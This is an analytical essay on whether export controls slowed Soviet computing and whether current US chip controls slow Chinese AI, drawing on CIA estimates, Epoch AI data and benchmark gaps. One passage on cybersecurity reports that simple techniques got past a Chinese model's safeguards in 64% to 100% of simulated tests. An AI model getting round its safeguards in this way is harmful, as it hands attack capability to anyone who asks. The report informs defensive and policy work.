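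Output figures say little about how advanced the machines were. The lag in years between first deliveries is a better guide. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, gives dates for the first three rows below, and the last comes from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985):

| Milestone | West | Soviet Union | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that stores its own program | EDSAC (Britain), 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 |
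| Powerful transistor computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, 1964 | 6 |
| Successful use of integrated circuits in a sizeable computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 |
| Commercial supercomputer | Cray-1, 1976 | None before 1985 | At least 9 |

Four milestones are a small sample, but they show a lag that grew while the embargo was in force. By 1985 it varied widely between components:

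| Technology | American lead in years, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a country can deliver its first machine years before it makes many good ones. The CIA thought that accounting for quality and quantity would add several years to most of the leads, and about four years to the lead in mainframes. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

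A CIA memorandum of September 1986 used a third measure, total computing power. It put Soviet scientific computing at about 1% of the American total and estimated that a single Western supercomputer would have added between 10% and 100% to it. This implies that the Soviet total equalled one to ten such machines, and the American total 100 to 1,000. This is probably the best argument for strict controls on supercomputers, because a sale that made no difference to the lag in years could still have doubled the computing power available to Soviet scientists.

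### Causes inside the Soviet Union

In 1985, CIA analysts gave many reasons for the Soviet lag in computing. Factory managers who met their production quotas had little reason to take risks on new products. Secrecy between institutes wasted effort. Designers sometimes had to start again because the factory could not build the computer they had designed. Officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

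Export controls are not on the list. This is weaker evidence that they had little effect than it seems, since the analysts may have taken the embargo for granted and concentrated on Soviet failings. The analysts also expected the Soviet Union to narrow particular gaps if it obtained complete factories or detailed know-how from the West or Japan, which implies that withholding these had some effect.

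Still, Goodman's history suggests that the lag began with Soviet decisions. In the 1950s Soviet engineers favoured analogue computers, which represent numbers as voltages and were good at scientific calculation. American companies found a huge market for digital computers that could process business records. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version, the M-220, in about 15 years. Goodman thinks that the Soviet armed forces could have had something better than the M-220 before 1964 if they had pressed for it. The government also stopped its specialists from travelling abroad, where they could have learned much legally.

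Many of the computers that did reach users stood idle. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept one in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked three hours a day instead of the planned 15. The institute's branch in Bukhara had not used its computer since 1974. Replacing a faulty part could take a year.

Free trade would have done little for an institute like that. But the armed forces and the KGB, the customers CoCom cared about, got far better service than ordinary users, so waste in the civilian economy doesn't show that a weapons laboratory would have wasted an American supercomputer.

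### Copying IBM

In 1965 the Soviet Union began making the Ural-10 series, three computers of different sizes that were meant to run the same programs. They were hard to program and badly suited to business records, and factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them. IBM launched its System/360 family at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970.

The Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360. It announced the project, later called Ryad, in December 1967, and then persuaded its East European allies to join. The East Germans, who were already working on their own copy, argued for the IBM design. The main attraction was the software, on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years.

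Ryad engineers built their own hardware to execute the same instructions as IBM's machines, so that it could run IBM's programs, rather than reproducing IBM's circuits part by part. According to Goodman, this took them as long as IBM had needed to develop the original, and the results were less reliable. The first Ryads appeared seven to eight years after the IBM machines they were based on. The lag was no shorter for the second generation, which was based on IBM's System/370.

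Copying gave Soviet users a much better family of computers than the Ural, but it also meant a lag, because work on a copy could start only once the original had proved itself. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history thesis, argues that this policy and Western controls together widened the gap with the West. In 1967 the United States relaxed its rules to let Eastern Europe buy production lines for simple computers. Within months the Soviet leadership moved resources from its own computer research to foreign technology, which made Soviet progress depend on governments that wanted to hold it back. If Cappiello is right, partly relaxing the embargo did lasting damage to Soviet computing.

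The timing is only suggestive. Goodman attributes the choice to the 360's success, and by 1967 another Soviet ministry had begun using the 360's instruction set in its own computers. Soviet institutes also continued to design original scientific computers, such as the Elbrus. The Ural's failure also makes it doubtful that an independent Soviet industry would have kept up.

The copies do help to show where controls could have mattered. The delay before a copy appears has three parts:

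lag = time to obtain the original + time to copy it + time to start production

The CIA thought Soviet engineers needed one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor, but Soviet versions appeared four to seven years after the originals. The copy of Intel's 8086 appeared after six years, which leaves two to five years for obtaining the chip and learning to manufacture the copy.

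A ban on chip sales only delays buyers, who can carry a mass-produced chip home in a pocket. A ban on chipmaking machines slows production, which probably hurt the Soviet Union more. Soviet engineers often split a processor across several simple chips because their factories struggled to make complex ones. Low output also made it harder for the factories to improve, since manufacturers learn which steps ruin chips by making many of them.

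### Where the embargo had an effect

The Soviet Union repeatedly tried to buy complete integrated-circuit factories from the West. In 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and American controls had so far denied the Soviets the technology. The agency judged that, with Western equipment and know-how, the Soviet Union might by 1975 produce a computer suitable for processing economic data.

The refusals did not prevent several Ryad models from reaching production by early 1974. But by then Soviet agents were illegally buying chipmaking equipment in bulk. The Ryads therefore show what the Soviet Union could do while evading the embargo, and it might have taken much longer if evasion had been prevented.

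One factory the Soviet Union did manage to buy was a disappointment. A Japanese company built it in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on wires and resists radiation. The company handed over the factory in December 1976, with documents detailed enough to build duplicates. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of what it should have made. The cause was poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company also stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

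This is one factory in its first months, but it shows that buying the best equipment was not enough when local suppliers could not support it. Eight million bits is only about one megabyte, though the Soviet armed forces may have found even that useful, since American missiles had used the same kind of memory in their guidance computers.

The case for controls is strongest for supercomputers. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett, 2001) reprints the main findings of a secret CIA report from May 1986. By then the Soviet Union had acquired Western machines up to the VAX class, but probably nothing more powerful. Its best scientific computers were at least 20 times slower than Western ones. The CIA estimated that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve Soviet development time.

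Weapons designers without fast computers had to run more physical tests, employ larger teams and accept delays or worse performance. They coped well when designing the re-entry vehicles that carry missile warheads, but the lack of fast computers severely held them back in some other fields. In a 1985 study, the CIA likewise concluded that the shortage had probably delayed or weakened systems such as missile defence. It had too little information to judge the effect on most other weapons.

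Halving the development time would save about five years on a ten-year project. The CIA's estimate compares the embargo with no controls at all, which no Western government was proposing, and the published findings don't explain how the agency reached it. The agency also doubted that the advantage could last. It expected desktop computers as powerful as the supercomputers of 1986 to cost less than $10,000 within 10 to 15 years, and thought it would be virtually impossible to keep them from the Soviet Union.

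Maurice Mountain, a Pentagon official, similarly estimated that controls caused a delay of two to five years. The British economist Philip Hanson was more cautious, concluding that the embargo had probably delayed Soviet military progress. His conclusion is hard to dispute, since Soviet ministries would hardly have spent so much on smuggling if they could have done equally well without the goods.

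The Pentagon claimed that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. On those figures, the acquisitions saved the Soviet Union four to eight years, and a perfect embargo would have delayed it by as much. But this estimate attributes all the progress that Soviet engineers made to acquisitions. The initial lead of 10–12 years also looks too high for microprocessors, because the earliest Soviet ones that the CIA identified date from 1976, only five years after Intel's first. In 1985 the CIA expected the American lead in microprocessors to grow.

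### What East German spies gained

The best statistical evidence concerns East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) relates the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 to the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry. Comparing industries is a better test than comparing a communist country with a capitalist one, because all the East German industries had the same planners and the same kind of incentives.

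A study of East German industrial espionage estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites an earlier version of the study, which found that West German productivity was 3.6 times the East German level and that espionage had raised productivity in East German electronics by 41%. Together, the two versions imply that West German productivity would have been about 4.2 times the East German level without the spying. Espionage therefore closed only a small part of the overall gap, but it made a large difference in electronics, the industry that mattered most to CoCom.

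A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, and industries that were already close to West German standards benefited most. Both findings support keeping the control list short. They also suggest that a technically strong rival gains more from each leak than a weak one does.

These results don't directly give an estimate of CoCom's effect. Some of the stolen information was probably never under embargo, and obtaining a secret report is different from obtaining a machine. East German spies also worked in their own language, so Soviet industry may have gained less from each document. But the study does show that outside technology could raise productivity in a planned economy, which is evidence against the view that central planning made the embargo irrelevant.

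### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of the planned economy, because they differed in both. Comparing the Soviet Union with Bulgaria is a little more useful. Bulgaria began making a 200-megabyte disk drive about six years after IBM, while the Soviet Union announced one about ten years after IBM. CoCom embargoed both countries, so the embargo alone cannot explain the four-year difference. But the Ryad partners specialised, so the Soviet Union may have been later because its planners were content to buy Bulgarian drives.

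Goodman thought that some East European countries had more computing capability per head than the Soviet Union, perhaps because they had more contact with Western specialists. These countries also had better access to Western machines. According to the CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities*, the best computers in Eastern Europe were imports that CoCom's rules allowed. This suggests that access to the West helped, but it does not show whether the machines or the contacts mattered more.

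Software is another partial test of the embargo's effect. IBM's programs and manuals were so widely available that Goodman saw no effective way to deny them to the Soviet bloc, yet the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in large software systems. Much of that lag must have had causes other than the embargo. The embargo may still have contributed indirectly, since programmers with slow computers and little memory could not write or run large systems.

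A proper test would follow many products over time and compare those that CoCom began to control with similar ones that it left alone:

effect of controls = change in lag for newly controlled products − change in lag for uncontrolled products

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet lag in a newly embargoed type of computer grew from five years to eight, while the lag in similar uncontrolled machines grew from five to six. The controls would account for two of the three extra years. A researcher could also check whether the lag shrank after CoCom relaxed a control.

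Much of the evidence needed to test whether CoCom slowed Soviet computing exists. Members' published national lists show roughly what CoCom controlled and when, and the CIA dated the first deliveries of many Soviet products. The hardest problem is that CoCom chose products to control partly because the Soviet Union was bad at making them, so the Soviet lag in those products might have grown even without the controls. Smuggling would also make the measured effect smaller than that of a fully enforced embargo.

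The answer also depends on whether one measures the Soviet computer industry or the computing power available to Soviet users. If CoCom allowed sales of a computer, Soviet ministries might import it and cancel their own version. The industry would then fall further behind while users gained computing power. A researcher would have to measure both, because a control can protect a technological lead and also leave the rival's army with fewer computers, or it can let the army have computers while weakening the domestic factories that might one day have supplied them.

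## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably cut China's computing power a good deal, but the best Chinese AI models are still only months behind the best American ones. In 2026 Huawei's AI chips trailed Nvidia's by about four years, while the gap in models was two to ten months, depending on the test. Chinese developers keep that gap small partly by renting foreign chips and perhaps by learning from American models.

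### A tenth of the world's computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, uses customs records to track where AI chips go. This is possible because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. By its count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026), puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026.

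China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere:

(10% ÷ 18%) ÷ (90% ÷ 82%) ≈ 0.5

If China had the same number of chips but they were of average quality, it would have 18% of the world's computing power, eight percentage points more than its actual share. That difference is a crude estimate of how much the limits on chip quality have reduced its share. Some Chinese buyers would have chosen cheaper chips anyway, but without controls they would probably have bought more chips too.

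Customs records miss smuggled chips and may miss those that Huawei makes in China, though including Huawei's would make little difference. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, three of them in China, have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's total. This puts the world's total at about 44 million H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 1.5 million AI chips of its two main models by March 2026, which together provide roughly 2% of that computing power.

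Cottier and Bye also used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the site's electrical power from the cooling equipment on the roofs and worked out which chips Huawei could have installed there. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

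Chinese companies also rent computing power from chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s would add almost a quarter to the computing power China has at home. The 2027 forecast came out before the American rule on remote access took effect in November, and that rule could prevent much of the growth.

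### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia, or 6% at most.

Much of even this output depends on foreign parts. The table is based on Epoch's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. In the last column, a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5.

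| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, of a slower type | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stock from 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

On these figures, about 40% of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 relies on foreign memory, most of it from stocks that Epoch expects to run out this year.

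The table also shows that the 950 has less rated computing power than last year's 910C, although it supports the shorter number formats that newer AI models use. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis put at more than 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950, and it shrank each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres.

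Epoch thinks Huawei did this to improve the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

If SMIC's process left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure invented for illustration, 26% of 910C dies and 45% of 950 dies would work. A wafer of 950 dies would therefore give about 1.7 times as much working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies. SMIC's real yield is not public. The "below 50%" figure in press reports such as 3DTested's is an assumption in a calculation, not a measurement.

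### Memory and chipmaking machines

High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's biggest constraint in 2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

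The United States restricted memory more than two years after it restricted AI chips, so Huawei had time to stock up on foreign memory. This is a good argument for controlling all the essential parts of a product at once.

After memory, the main obstacle will be the chips themselves. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chip will use. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current best, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Chinese factories can still expand with the older machines they stockpiled before the Dutch and Japanese controls. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

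Huawei hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It said it would make chips comparable to TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031, three years after TSMC's target. In May, Fortune (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC, so the gap will shrink by two years if Huawei and TSMC both keep to their plans. But Epoch doesn't expect the first Huawei AI chip with stacked circuits until 2030, and Nvidia may ship its own in 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

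### The gap between models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and the best American models are closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models to measure China's lag. The measure is imperfect, since laboratories in both countries may have better models that they haven't released.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a public closed model first reached an open model's test score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

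The gap in scores varies in the same way. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on another index and the best closed model 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Because American companies then released better models, Kimi trailed by 11 to 12 points by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

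Averages and specialised tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compare cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

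| Test | Gap in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 2 at release, 3 a month later | November–December 2026 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 on average | January–May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 | October 2026 |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 | – |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 | – |

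The gap is larger on private tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for public ones. The real gap is therefore probably closer to six months than three, and it has not clearly grown since the controls began. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap on Epoch's index at about three months in October 2025, but the AISI figures moved the other way.

### Why a big hardware gap gives a small model gap

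Better methods let developers build a model of a given ability with less computing power each year, so a country with fewer chips can reach the same point later:

delay in years = log(American ÷ Chinese computing power) ÷ log(yearly fall in the computing power needed)

Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, again an invented figure. If Chinese developers had a seventh of the computing power of American developers, they would be 21 months behind. They are closer than that, so something else must be helping them.

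One explanation is that the comparison should be between companies, not countries. American computing power is spread over several rival laboratories, and much of it goes to answering users' questions instead of training models. If a Chinese company's largest training run were half the size of an American one, the formula would give a delay of less than eight months, which is about what the tests show. The companies seldom publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders can't check this.

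The hardware gap limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, which general tests of its best model don't measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that hardware constraints and state policy are pushing Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

Smuggled chips also help, though they are a small part of the total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, less than 2% of China's computing power. This estimate covers only one smuggling route, and smuggled chips are more useful for training than the average chip, but renting still seems to matter much more.

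The contribution of learning from American models is the hardest to measure. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. American laboratories tightened their defences against this in 2026, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a major new flagship model. Critics concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, counters that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro appeared in October despite the defences, and that the company credits its own architecture for the gains of the preceding model, K3.

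K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the argument, because it would still contain anything K3 had learned from American models. The two share a base model, and K3.1 Pro differs mainly in having had more reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves by trial and error (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A strong Chinese base model trained entirely after the defences went up would be better evidence.

### The case that computing power holds China back

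Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A founder may prefer to blame chips for other difficulties, but Huawei's conduct supports his claim. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

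The shortage may also cause China to lose researchers. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese AI researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more computing power there.

Supporters of the controls can add that the effect should grow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power and argues that this advantage matters more as AI improves. If AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a country with nine times the computing power can run far more of these systems and more of their experiments. On this view, a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models in 2026 is a poor guide to the gap in 2029.

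This side has difficulty explaining why the advantage in chips has not already widened the gap. According to 4o4-ai's summary of Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, finds it "surprising" that closed models have not pulled further ahead. He does think they are more robust than open models with similar scores.

### Can China absorb what the Soviet Union could not?

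Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the Soviet Union fell behind because it could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. They cite a chemical plant whose managers had British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns. Soviet enterprises had few direct links with one another, so a factory that learned something rarely passed it on. China, they write, by contrast improves on the banned technology it obtains. Huawei, which American commentators had called crippled, recovered by expanding into new products and writing its own operating system.

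Galeev and Sastry add that China sells its technology abroad, while the Soviet Union rarely exported computers, even within the Eastern bloc. They also note that China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, whereas the Soviet Union got only a handful of American engineers. But they see some Soviet-style waste in China too, where companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently.

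The argument fits some technologies much better than others:

| | Soviet Union, about 1985 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4–6 years behind in microprocessors | About 4 years behind in AI chips |
| Output | Perhaps 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than the non-communist world | About 25 times less computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia |
| Software | 5–10 years behind in large systems | Months behind in AI models |

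In software, China is far closer to the United States than the Soviet Union ever was. In processors, it lags by about four years, much as the Soviet Union did, although it makes far more of them. The comparison is rough because a four-year lag in AI chips today is not equivalent to one in microprocessors then. But it suggests that China absorbs technology fastest when it can get it from papers, people and other companies' models. Making chips also requires machines and memory that other countries can refuse to sell.

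### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA that American controls since the 1990s have encouraged China to invest in chips, and that it now ranks third in chip production. He expects the present controls to leave China with stronger AI and chip industries. His best example is Turkey, which asked to buy American drones and built its own when the United States refused. Turkish drones are now cheaper than American ones, and many observers think they are better.

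The 2022 controls can't have caused the Chinese government's ambition to make its own chips, because its main policies are older. The government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. In 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Investors founded the memory maker CXMT in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List.

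This weakens the popular claim that China turned to self-sufficiency only after October 2022. It doesn't refute Lewis, because the United States was restricting computer and chip exports to China long before 2014.

The controls probably changed what Chinese companies bought. Before them, customers usually preferred foreign chips and machines, so subsidising Chinese ones did little for their makers. After the controls, Huawei and SMIC had to look for Chinese suppliers, and Huawei launched its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. State funding also grew, with the third round of the chip fund, in 2024, worth about 344 billion yuan, roughly as much as the first two combined. Some of that increase would probably have come without the controls.

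But the controls also made the industry's work harder. Without them, Huawei could have had TSMC make the 950 with Samsung memory, and the chip would almost certainly have been better. Turkey's drone makers didn't have a comparable problem because they could buy many of their parts abroad. Lewis may therefore be right that the controls help Chinese makers of tools and memory, but they also leave Chinese AI companies with less computing power for years.

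The United States restricted exports of encryption, his example, until 1999, and its software companies lost ground to foreign ones. They recovered after the restrictions were lifted and came to dominate. A foreign industry that grows while controls are in place doesn't always survive when competition returns, though Beijing can protect its chipmakers by keeping Nvidia out.

### What a few months are worth

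Other analysts accept that controls only delay China and ask how useful the delay is. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears".

In cybersecurity, for example, defenders made good use of a short lead. In 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese model had similar abilities about five months later, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

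Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker. But even if they exaggerate the danger, defenders had several months to repair software before anyone could download such a tool. Nobody knows how much of that time came from the chip controls and how much from Anthropic's head start in research. Even if the controls added only two months, that time was useful, though it would have been of little use if Anthropic had released its model to everyone on the first day.

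### What would change the argument

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power limits Chinese AI | The gap on private tests grows beyond a year as American companies install newer chips | The gap stays near six months through 2028 while the American share of computing power keeps rising |
| China absorbs and improves what it gets | Huawei comes within two years of Nvidia using only Chinese parts | Huawei's output falls after its foreign memory runs out |
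| Controls speed up China's chip industry | Chinese companies catch up faster in the tools and memory that America restricts than in similar products it does not | They catch up equally fast in both |
| Controls buy useful time | Defenders or governments finish specific safety work before Chinese models catch up | The lead passes and nobody has used it |

The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide the first good test. If it works, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented computing power during 2027, while their access to papers and American models stays about the same. A wider gap between American and Chinese models a year later would be strong evidence that computing power had been limiting their progress. If the gap doesn't change, supporters of the controls will have to show that Chinese companies found the chips elsewhere.
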